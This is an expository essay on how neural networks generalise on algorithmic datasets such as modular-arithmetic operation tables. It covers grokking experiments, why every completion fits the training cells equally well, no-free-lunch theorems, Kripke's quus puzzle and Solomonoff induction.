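# Generalisation on algorithmic datasets: discovering a hidden rule versus interpolating between samples

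## Operation tables as a test of generalisation

In machine learning, generalisation means giving right answers to cases that were not used in training. Researchers usually measure it on photographs, sentences or other real-world data, where nobody can write down the rule that leads from a case to its answer. In an algorithmic dataset the rule is known, because the dataset's maker applies a fixed, noise-free operation to every input in a finite set and records the results. The standard example is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by some number p. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes a little at a time. It receives some of the results and has to supply the rest.

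Networks can often fill in the missing answers in an operation table perfectly, but researchers disagree about whether this shows that they have discovered a hidden rule. Some argue that it must, because interpolation, which means predicting an unseen case from the answers to nearby seen cases, could not have produced the missing answers.

### A table with gaps

Addition modulo 5 has five symbols and twenty-five sums. The entry for 3 + 4 is 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

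| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An operation table is a grid that gives the value of a ∘ b for every pair of symbols a and b, where ∘ stands for whichever operation is used. Each entry is called a cell.

The table below is the same one with letters in place of the digits, the rows and columns in alphabetical order, and ten cells blank. Readers may like to fill in the blanks before going on.

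| ∘ | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | E | ? | D | A | ? |
| **B** | C | A | ? | ? | D |
| **C** | ? | E | ? | C | A |
| **D** | A | ? | C | D | ? |
| **E** | ? | D | A | ? | C |

From the top row down, the missing letters are C and B, E and B, D and B, B and E, B and E. (D stands for 0, A for 1, E for 2, B for 3 and C for 4.) An easy way to find them is to notice that no letter occurs twice in any row or column and assume that this also holds for the blanks. Only one way of filling them then remains. The completed table is a Latin square, which means that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. The solver has to supply that assumption, because writing A in all ten blanks would also be consistent with the fifteen printed cells.

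The fifteen printed cells correspond to the training cells of an experiment, and the ten blanks correspond to the held-out cells, which the experimenter leaves out of training and uses to test the network. A completion is a full table that agrees with every training cell. The addition table is one completion, the table with ten extra A's is another, and there are millions more. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one completion over others that fit the training cells equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The solver above had a preference for tables without repeats. A network's bias is harder to state, because it lies in the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure,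 and nobody writes it out as a rule.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) contrasts memorising with learning a rule, using three cells of the addition table modulo 5: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three facts and a procedure that adds modulo 5 both make no training errors. For 2 + 4, the procedure returns 1, but the lookup table has no entry for it.

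### What goes into the network

Networks compute with numbers, so the experimenter has to turn symbols into numbers, and a careless choice can give the network information that the symbols do not carry. In an example from Google's machine learning course, if the car colour orange is numbered 1 and black is numbered 5, a model will treat black as five times as meaningful as orange.

One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each symbol its own input coordinate. Modulo 5, the symbol 0 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the symbol 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two different symbols differ in two coordinates and lie √2 apart, so 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 0. The input for a cell joins two such lists end to end, giving ten coordinates, two of which are 1.

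A network typically starts by multiplying the one-hot list by a matrix of weights, which gives one column of that matrix. This column is the symbol's embedding, the list of numbers that the network learns to use for the symbol. Embeddings usually start out random, so if the embeddings of 3 and 4 end up close together, it is because of training.

In an early example, Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (2000) trained a system on arithmetic modulo 10. Arbitrary symbols stood for the ten numbers and for nine operations (adding 0 to 4 and subtracting 1 to 4), which gave 90 facts. The system learned a point in the plane for each number and a two-by-two matrix for each operation. After training on 70 randomly chosen facts, it answered all 90 correctly. The numbers lay at the corners of a regular polygon, and the operations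 were rotations. The numbers were not in their usual order around the polygon, so adding 1 meant a turn of 108 degrees, or three corners, instead of 36 degrees. The arithmetic still worked because adding 1 was always the same turn. Paccanaro and Hinton wrote that the system "had to discover structure implicit in the data", so the description of such learning as discovery dates back at least to 2000.

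Eight years later, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, Sutskever and Hinton made the problem harder by using twelve additions and twelve multiplications modulo 12, which gave 288 facts. They represented both numbers and operations as four-by-four matrices and repeated each test with five random choices of held-out facts. The system made no errors with 30 facts held out, an average of 6.8 with 60, and 24 with 90. They argued that a learner can get held-out facts right only if its inductive bias makes the true relation plausible, and that a learner with very many dimensions generalises badly because its bias makes almost any relation plausible.

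### The experiments of 2022

The test in its present form comes from the OpenAI paper *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which used tables for twelve operations. Nine of the operations act on numbers modulo 97, and the other three act on the 120 permutations of five objects. These permutations form a group called S₅. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and inverses. The numbers modulo 97 also form a group under addition, and their addition table has 9,409 cells.

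The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding embeddings. It read each equation as a sequence of tokens (a, ∘, b, =) and had to produce the answer. Each number or permutation was a single token, without its decimal digits or written-out rearrangement, so the network could learn about it only from the equations in which it occurred. Some tables that look different to a person are therefore the same problem for the network. For example, renaming 1, 2, 4 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns their multiplication modulo 5 into addition modulo 4. Power and colleagues point out that a similar renaming works for every prime p, turning multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p into addition modulo p − 1.

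For each run, they drew a share of the cells at random for training and kept the rest for the test. They likened the task to filling in a Sudoku, though a Sudoku player knows the rules before starting and the network has only the filled cells. Given enough of the table, the networks could fill in the blanks for all but a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reuses this set-up for addition modulo 97, with half of the cells for training.

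Most of these runs used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. In the form that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, each step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← w − ηλw − ηu

Here u is the correction the algorithm computes from the training errors, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The textbook gives 0.01 as a common value for λ. Power and colleagues set it to 1, with η = 0.001, so the decay shrank each weight by 0.1 per cent per step. Without these corrections, a weight would lose almost two thirds of its size in a thousand steps. The decay therefore keeps reshaping the network after it has fitted the training cells, when the corrections become small.

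The best-known run in the paper, however, used no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. The model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Excluding division by zero leaves 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, which *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), using the same split, divides into 4,656 for training and 4,656 to fill in.

Accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells stayed near the level of guessing, about one in 97, until step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out cells, a penalty that is heaviest for confident wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Most practitioners would have stopped the run long before the loss began to fall. At the paper's usual batch of 512 cells per step, a million steps take the network through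 its training cells about 110,000 times.

Power and colleagues used the name grokking for a jump in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted the training cells. Zhao measures it by the ratio of the steps needed to reach a chosen accuracy on the held-out cells to the steps needed to reach it on the training cells. For the division run, this ratio is around a thousand. It is a rough measure because it depends on the chosen accuracy.

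### The delay and the answer

These tables became famous for the delay before the network generalises, but why it fills in the blanks correctly at all is a separate question. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that a grokking curve mixes the quality of the final predictor with the time training takes to reach it.

In experiments, networks have generalised without a long delay after fitting the training cells. Power and colleagues saw long delays when the share of the table used for training was close to the smallest from which the network generalised within the allotted steps. When they trained on more of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out cells rose more nearly together, and the network still filled in the blanks.

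In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a network on 40% of the table for S₅. In ordinary runs, held-out accuracy reached 95% after a median of 64,050 steps. When they confined the embeddings to a particular small subspace, the median fell to 150 steps, and the network generalised before it had fitted its training cells. They calculated that subspace from the group's complete multiplication table, including the held-out cells, so the network had help that an ordinary learner lacks. The result still shows that a network can find the right completion without a long period of memorising first. Even if no one had ever observed a delay before generalisation, researchers would still have to explain why a network that fits 4,656 cells of a division table also gets the other 4,656 right, when so many other completions fit the training cells just as well.

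### The claim about discovery

One answer is that the task leaves a network no other way to succeed. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) gives a short three-part argument for this view when introducing modular arithmetic.

1. The data have no distribution in the usual sense. Ordinary examples come from some underlying distribution, often an unknown one, whereas an algorithmic dataset is a finite and complete list of inputs with their outputs, fixed by a deterministic operation.
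2. The training cells do not favour one completion over another. In the paper's words, "any hypothesis consistent with training examples can initially seem plausible from a statistical perspective", and the reason it gives is that no known distribution governs the data.
3. The difficulty therefore lies "not in interpolating unseen samples but in discovering the underlying relation". AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamentally different task from ordinary generalisation, and that it requires a model to internalise the algorithm itself.

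In the second part, "can initially seem plausible" is weaker than "is equally plausible", the claim that the conclusion appears to need and the one worth testing. "Interpolation", in the third part, has two meanings. Many papers on grokking, including the one by Power and colleagues, say that a network "interpolates" its training data when it matches them exactly. AlquBoj and colleagues use the word for predicting unseen cases. From here on, "interpolation" has this second meaning, and "fitting" means an exact match to the training cells.

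The paper's experiments are about how embeddings slow training, and none was designed to test this argument. The argument's parts are also more independent than the "therefore" suggests. A complete table might have a perfectly good distribution and still leave its blanks undetermined, and interpolation might fail for reasons unrelated to distributions. The following sections therefore test each part separately, starting with the distribution.

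## How a complete table differs from a sample of a population

Statisticians call a sample independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every example comes from the same probability distribution and no draw affects another. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. Much of machine learning theory treats training data as i.i.d. draws from a population, such as photographs or sentences, that nobody could list in full. People who say an algorithmic dataset has no distribution usually mean that it was not drawn from a population in this way.

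Most experiments on operation tables choose the training cells by a random split, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes as sampling "uniformly without replacement". Every cell has the same chance of selection, as in i.i.d. sampling, but the draws are not independent, because no cell can be drawn twice.

| | i.i.d. sample of a population | Random split of an operation table |
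|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | Sometimes wrong or ambiguous | Always correct |
| **Repeated inputs** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Size of the domain** | Usually unknown | p² cells |
| **Accuracy on unseen inputs** | An estimate from a test sample | An exact count over all held-out cells |

With noisy data, a network can usually lower its training loss only so far before it has to memorise the noise. The answers in a complete table are all correct, so training can keep lowering the loss and changing the network without memorising noise. In one run on addition modulo 97 in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, the network fitted its training cells after about 1,000 passes. The training loss then fell from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 by the time held-out accuracy approached 99%. The run used no weight decay, so the small remaining training errors were enough to keep changing the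 weights.

Papers on grokking are often imprecise about whether training examples can repeat. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, describes its training data as i.i.d. samples that make up a fraction of the p² combinations. If the samples were literally i.i.d., 4,704 draws from the 9,409 sums modulo 97 would include only about 3,700 different cells, or 39% of the table, and about 1,000 repeats. A second copy of an input can help to average out errors in noisy data, but these sums have no noise, so a repeat adds no information. The missing cells could determine whether a network generalises. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, a network generalised late when it trained on 45% of this table and did not fully generalise when it trained on 40%.

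An experimenter can test every input if the table is small enough. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of the sums modulo 97 for training and the other 7,527 for testing, so its accuracy figures have no sampling error for that split. The table for adding twenty numbers modulo 97 is also finite, but it has about 5 × 10³⁹ possible inputs, so experimenters have to test on a sample.

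### A distribution over cells

Strictly speaking, a complete table does have a distribution. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines modular addition as a learning problem with a uniform distribution over all p² pairs of an input and its answer. The table is therefore the population, and the population error, or expected error on a fresh draw, is the share of cells that the network gets wrong.

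Standard theory applies when the training cells are drawn at random from the table. Mohamadi and colleagues study a two-layer network and its margin, the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds the best score of any wrong one. They prove that if the margin on the training data is close to the largest possible given the size of the largest weight, the population error is small with high probability once the number of training examples exceeds roughly p^(5/3). This is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table's p² cells, so the share needed shrinks as p grows. The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, a general method for bounding error from i.i.d. samples, and the bound depends on which tables such networks can easily represent. The theorem assumes independent draws, which can repeat cells, but a random split has no repeats and so gives the network at least as many different cells for the same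 number of examples.

AlquBoj and colleagues themselves rely on a distribution elsewhere in their paper, where they explain slow training in terms of the probability that a given symbol appears in a training batch.

The distribution of the inputs contains no information about the answers. A uniform distribution over pairs (a, b) is the same for addition, for subtraction and for a table filled by rolling a 97-sided die. A person could know this distribution exactly and still not know what 3 + 4 is. The distribution that Mohamadi and colleagues use does contain the answers, but only because it is the complete table in another form, so anyone who knew it would already know every held-out cell.

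In ordinary data, the inputs alone can help a learner guess where the boundary between classes lies. Unlabelled photographs of cats, for example, may form a cluster separate from photographs of lorries. In an operation table, the inputs fill the same square grid whatever the operation, so there are no clusters to find. A narrower version of the first part of the argument therefore holds, namely that the way an experimenter samples the cells gives no reason to prefer one answer over another for the cells left out.

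### Two error rates

When the population is vast, a new draw almost never repeats a training example, so researchers can treat population error and error on unseen examples as the same. In a complete table, the two errors can be very different because a new draw is often a cell from the training set.

Suppose that a network memorises 4,704 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97 and guesses the other 4,705. It gets about one guess in 97 right, or 49 cells. Its accuracy is about 50.5% on the whole table and 1% on the held-out cells. More generally, if a network has fitted all its training cells, which make up a share f of the table, and its held-out accuracy is h, then

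accuracy on the whole table = f + (1 − f)h

The first term rises with the size of the training set even if the network has learned nothing beyond the cells it has stored.

A theorem about population error on a complete table counts the training cells as well as the held-out ones, so the held-out error can be higher than the population error. An error of 1% on the table modulo 97 means 94 wrong cells, and all of them may be held-out cells. The held-out error is then 2% if half of the table was used for training, and 10% if nine tenths was. A lookup table that stores 99% of the cells and guesses the rest has a population error just under 1%.

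Held-out accuracy can also fall well below chance. Gu and colleagues trained networks on Latin squares with 97 symbols, built from random matchings instead of addition. The networks fitted their training cells in all 24 runs, but their held-out accuracy ended below 0.14%, against 1.03% for guessing. Gu and colleagues point out that symbols never repeat in a row or column of a Latin square, so a network that reuses symbols it has seen in a held-out cell's row or column can do worse than random guessing. A fresh sample of a large population doesn't have this constraint, because a label that is correct for one example can also be correct for another.

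### What a held-out test can establish

A trained network already gives an answer for every cell when it is tested, so the test concerns one particular completion. If that completion is wrong on 1% of the held-out cells, the chance that 300 randomly chosen held-out cells are all correct is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A researcher who finds no errors in 300 such cells can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate on the held-out cells is below about 1%.

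The calculation holds for any operation, provided that the completion is fixed before the checks and the cells to check are chosen at random. A modest number of further cells can therefore show that a given completion is nearly right, even though the training cells alone cannot show which completion is right.

It matters whether a hypothesis is chosen before or after seeing the test results. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes an imaginary statistician who picks a random hypothesis that fits the training data, tests it on held-out cases, and picks another whenever one fails. (Sutherland also co-wrote *Why Do You Grok?*) The hypothesis that finally passes is still random everywhere outside the training and test cases.

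The five-letter puzzle with ten blanks shows why. Suppose the statistician fills the blanks at random and checks two of them. About one attempt in 25 gets both right. Selecting such an attempt leaves each of the other eight blanks with the same one-in-five chance of being right as before, because nothing connects them to the two that were checked.

With 300 checks modulo 97, only about one random completion in 10⁵⁹⁶ would pass, so nobody could find one by trying completions at random. If a network passes on its first attempt, its inductive bias must have favoured the right answers before the test began.

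A milder version of the problem arises when researchers train many networks and keep the one that does best on the held-out cells. If they choose among 1,000 completions fixed in advance, 300 checks are too few, because each completion with 1% errors has a 4.9% chance of passing and there may be many such completions. About 985 checks without an error give the same 95% confidence in whichever completion they choose. Checking the whole table avoids this problem, since a completion with no wrong cells is correct however the researchers chose it.

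### Which cells the network sees

The distribution of inputs can affect whether a network finds the answers, even though it does not contain them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that, for large primes p, a suitable random split leaves both training and held-out cells in every row, column and answer class, with probability above 1 − 2/√p. At p = 97, with half of the table used for training, the chance that a particular row has no training cells is less than one in 10²⁹. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed cells less evenly, withholding whole squares or strips, and this lowered the best accuracy a network could reach.

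AlquBoj and colleagues varied how the training cells were chosen without removing a whole block of the table. They trained a two-layer network with an embedding layer on tables modulo 97, held out a random 20% of the cells for testing, and chose 30% of the table for training in three ways. The uniform split spread the combinations of a and b evenly, the random split left their spread to chance, and the skewed split favoured some values of a.

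With the skewed split, the network fitted its training cells but levelled off at a lower held-out accuracy. It usually generalised faster with the uniform split than with the random one, but the difference shrank as the batch grew to 512 cells and beyond.

AlquBoj and colleagues explain these results by how often each embedding receives a correction. If symbol i appears in a batch with probability pᵢ, the expected change in its embedding eᵢ at each step is

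−ηλeᵢ − ηpᵢgᵢ

where η and λ are again the learning rate and the strength of the decay, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of the correction. The decay acts at every step, whereas the correction arrives only when the symbol appears. A batch of 64 randomly chosen cells has 128 places for symbols, and any given symbol will be missing from about 27% of such batches. With 512 cells the figure is about one batch in 40,000, which fits the shrinking advantage of the uniform split.

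This explanation may be incomplete, because the skewed split also gives the network fewer facts about some symbols. The network might have done badly even if training had corrected every embedding equally often. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

An uneven training set can also help. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) deals with sums of many numbers and describes an earlier method that trains on inputs with more zeros than a uniform draw would contain. These sums are easier because fewer terms matter. The test inputs are still uniform, and the paper proves that this deliberate mismatch can leave a gap between training and test performance. But without some bias towards easier sums, even the training loss does not fall within a practical amount of computing.

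Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) give such mismatches a much larger role in *Grokking Explained*. They argue that grokking comes from a distribution shift, a difference between the distributions of the training and test data, and that sparse training data cause grokking by producing this shift.

Carvalho and colleagues experimented with artificial clusters of points and images of handwritten digits rather than operation tables. In one dataset, each of four classes consisted of two clusters, and the centres of all eight clusters were equally far apart. When the researchers removed some clusters from training, the networks stayed at a lower test accuracy. When they put back a few examples, in some tests only one for every hundred from each of the other clusters, the networks generalised late. In a second dataset, clusters of the same class lay close together, and networks generalised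 late even without any examples from the missing clusters. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to information from the neighbouring clusters.

These results show that an uneven sample can produce a delay, but they are weaker evidence about operation tables. A few points can determine the class of a whole cluster because the other points lie near them, but cells in a table have no such clusters. Calling sparse data a distribution shift is also a problem, because a small random sample comes from the same distribution as a large one, although chance makes it less even. With 30% of the sums modulo 97 used for training, a row has 29 training cells on average, and the counts typically range from about 18 to about 40 across the 97 rows.

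Addition gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). In another experiment, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* split the addition table modulo 97 into parts of 4,705 and 4,704 cells, as in an ordinary half-and-half split, but always kept these mirrored cells in the same part. This did not make the symbols appear systematically less evenly in the training set, yet the network no longer generalised in any of ten runs with different seeds and splits. The runs used no weight decay and ended after 150,000 passes through the training cells, so they do not rule out generalisation later in training or with weight decay.

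An ordinary random split separates about half of the mirrored pairs, so the training set includes at least one cell from about three quarters of the pairs. The mirrored split covers only half of them. When the experimenters allowed more pairs to separate, late generalisation returned between 65% and 68% coverage. When they varied the size of a random training set, it appeared between 64% and 70% coverage. For this table, the share of pairs covered predicted the outcome better than the number of training cells did.

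The same symmetry affects what a held-out score means. A lookup table that ignored the order of a and b, but contained no other information about addition, would get about half of the held-out cells right under a random split and about 1% under the mirrored split.

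## Why every completion fits the training cells equally well

In the second part of their argument, AlquBoj and colleagues claim that the training cells do not favour one completion over another. They attribute this to the lack of a known distribution, but counting is enough to prove it, without reference to distributions.

Ebtekar and colleagues state the result for any finite problem. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers to m of the inputs. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with these m answers. For any unseen input, each of the k possible answers comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

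A function that matches the m known answers can take any of k values at each of the other n − m inputs. These choices are independent, so k^(n−m) functions fit the examples. At any unseen input, each of the k values appears in k^(n−m−1) of these functions.

Here is addition modulo 3 with five of its nine cells shown.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 0 |
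| **2** | ? | 0 | ? |

Four blanks with three options each give 3⁴ = 81 completions. Of these, 27 have a 0 in the top right corner, 27 have a 1 there and 27 have a 2. The same is true of the other three blanks.

A learner that sees only the five printed cells must fill in the other four. Whatever answers it gives, one of the 81 tables agrees with all four, 8 agree with three, 24 with two, 32 with one and 16 with none, so on average it gets a third of the blanks right. A learner that adds modulo 3 therefore has the same distribution of scores over the 81 tables as one that writes 0 everywhere. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this holds even for learners that do not fit the training data, because the examples are the same whichever of the 81 tables they came from.

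A table modulo 97 with 4,704 cells shown and 4,705 held out has 97⁴⁷⁰⁵ completions, or about 10⁹³⁴⁸. Whatever values a learner puts in the held-out cells, at least 5% of them will be right in fewer than one in 10⁸¹ of these completions. Gromov (2023) similarly notes in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that no network could generalise on the overwhelming majority of the p^(p²) possible complete tables modulo p, since they include every way of putting random numbers in the cells.

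### The same result in Bayesian and frequentist terms

In Bayesian statistics, each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the data come in, and a likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, each hypothesis's probability given the data. With noise-free answers, the likelihood is 1 for a table that agrees with every training cell and 0 for any other.

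There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables for three symbols, and under a uniform prior each has probability 1/19,683. The five printed cells rule out 19,602 of them, leaving 81 with probability 1/81 each. The probability of a 2 in the top right-hand corner was one third before the learner saw any cells and is still one third afterwards, because under this prior the five cells give no information about the other four.

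In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that, under a uniform prior, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on the unseen inputs, where k is the number of possible outputs, whatever training set it receives. For a table modulo 97, this is 96/97, or about 99%.

Frequentist statisticians don't use a prior. If they pick a completion at random, they do no better than guessing on the held-out cells. A fixed rule for choosing among the completions might do much better, but that rule would be an inductive bias. In the view of Ebtekar and colleagues, the two schools differ in when they introduce a bias. Bayesians commit to one at the start, in the prior, while frequentists add it gradually through the hypotheses they think worth testing.

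### Why a smaller class does not break the tie

A standard way to avoid lucky fits in learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions. A small class is unlikely to contain a function that fits many examples by accident, so one that does fit will probably do about as well on new examples. Ebtekar and colleagues use arithmetic modulo 19 to show that this advice does not determine which completion to choose.

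Suppose that an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The other sixteen values are open, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. But the following cubic also fits, because the product is zero at each of the three known inputs:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19)

At 0 it gives 9.

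The natural objection to f₂ is that cubics are too flexible. Of the 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less modulo 19, nineteen pass through the three points, and each gives a different answer at 0. Of the 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀, only f₁ passes through all three.

However, f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In both this class and the class of lines, two examples determine one function and the third tests it. A random answer would pass that test one time in nineteen. The line f₁ passes it, and so does the cubic f₂.

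The usual statistical guarantees require a class fixed in advance, so statisticians have good reason to distrust the second class, which Ebtekar and colleagues built from f₂ after looking at the data. But anyone who had fixed the cubic class in advance would have had the same guarantee as someone who had fixed the lines. The theory doesn't favour either class, and the preference for lines comes from the reader.

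Adding x³ − 4x² to every line turns the first class into the second. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that changes of this kind, even shuffling the possible answers separately at every input, do not affect the standard measures of how flexible a class is. So for any class of operation tables that contains the addition table, there is a class of the same size that contains a scrambled table in its place. A researcher can use these measures to estimate how many cells a class needs, but not to choose between equally flexible classes.

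A preference for low degree would not always help either. The function that returns 0 for numbers below 10, and 10 for the rest, is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem a famous form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* reproduces his definition of a function called quus, written ⊕:

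x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Plus gives 125, while quus, which matches plus on all the smaller numbers, gives 5. A sceptic suggests that the person meant quus by "+" all along, and every sum the person has done is consistent with that. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, a handout on the philosophy of language, quotes the passage the puzzle depends on: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

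An operation table has quus-like completions too. One absurd-looking completion agrees with addition modulo 97 in all 4,704 training cells and has a 5 in every other cell, so it fits the training data perfectly.

Kripke's sceptic goes further than the counting argument. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) defends the usual reading of Kripke's book, on which the sceptic claims that even an omniscient being would find no fact that settles whether someone meant plus or quus. For an operation table, there is a fact that settles which rule was used, because the experimenter's program filled the cells by adding. An experimenter can also run the trained network on all 9,409 cells to see which table it has learned.

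The learner's difficulty is therefore closer to the problem of induction, and to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt this to AI safety with the word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, a system trained on safe responses was also trained on saferous ones.

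### What the proof assumes

The result depends on noise-free answers, on treating every table as a candidate, and on having no prior preference among the tables.

Adding noise does not break the tie between completions. Suppose that each printed answer in the 3×3 table has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, with both wrong symbols equally likely. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the true table matches all five printed cells is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so tables that do not fit those cells are now possible. But each printed answer is still evidence only about its own cell, so each symbol still has a one-in-three chance in every blank. Noise does matter to a learner that prefers some tables to others, because it may now favour a table that misses a few printed cells over one that fits them all.

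Ruling out some tables in advance can leave far fewer completions to choose from. For example, if no symbol may repeat in a row or column, only one of the 81 completions remains.

A learner can also single out a completion by preferring some tables to others, without ruling any out in advance. Suppose it assigns a tenth of its probability to the addition table modulo 3 and spreads the rest evenly over all 19,683 tables, addition included. After it sees the five printed cells, the probability of addition rises to 96%, because the cells rule out all but 80 of the other tables. Addition remains 2,188 times as probable as each of those 80, just as it was before the learner saw the cells.

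Preferring some completions over others does not always improve the expected score. Someone who is certain that the four blanks hold the same symbol, but has no idea which one, has a far from uniform prior and will still get only a third of the blanks right on average. Lattimore and Hutter cite an earlier proof that some non-uniform priors leave all algorithms with the same expected score.

### The no-free-lunch debate

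Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the best known. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every labelling of the inputs is equally likely. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved that every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. Everyone in the debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether it matters for problems that people actually want to solve.

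Lattimore and Hutter think the uniform prior is a bad assumption. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform prior over its possible colours makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Goldblum and colleagues make the related objection that a uniform prior puts almost all its weight on data without any pattern, while real data have patterns.

Both papers measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the record. Writing out a table modulo 97 takes about 62,100 bits. Fewer than one table in 10²⁹ can be printed by a program 100 bits shorter than that, but a line or two of code can print the addition table.

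Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. They also turned records of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still showed a bias towards the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, and even language models with random weights, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, and that this is why one kind of network can learn so many things.

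That preference cannot be quite the same as a preference for short formulas. The formula x³ + xy² + y is not much longer than x + y, yet Gromov reports that networks fail to generalise on it modulo 97 even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

#### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious attempt to turn simplicity into a prior is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every possible program and gives a string x the weight

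M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution, and prediction then follows by Bayes' rule. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce more output.

An example shows how strong such a prior can be. Suppose a program for the addition table modulo 97 takes 1,000 bits, which is a generous estimate. Its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Each training cell cuts the total weight of the patternless tables by a factor of 97, so after 152 cells addition outweighs all of them combined. A table that matches addition except for one wrong held-out cell fits the training cells just as well, but its program needs about 20 more bits to specify the cell and the wrong answer, which makes its weight roughly a million times smaller.

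Lattimore and Hutter's result about learning under this prior is much more modest, and they call it "extremely weak". They show that, for problems with two labels, some algorithm has an expected error below one half if there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set. The proof relies on the function that gives 1 everywhere. Its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are, so after an unbroken run of ones, guessing 1 again is better than chance.

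They also show that choosing the simplest function that fits can fail badly. For example, suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits and the answer is the first digit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. With a random training set, the simplest function is very likely to be the right one.

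#### The choice of language

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A language could have a one-word command for the quus-like table modulo 97 and need a longer program for addition. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for endless data but can matter a great deal for a finite table. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. They cite a proof that Solomonoff's prior, with a suitably chosen computer, can equal any distribution over strings of a given finite length.

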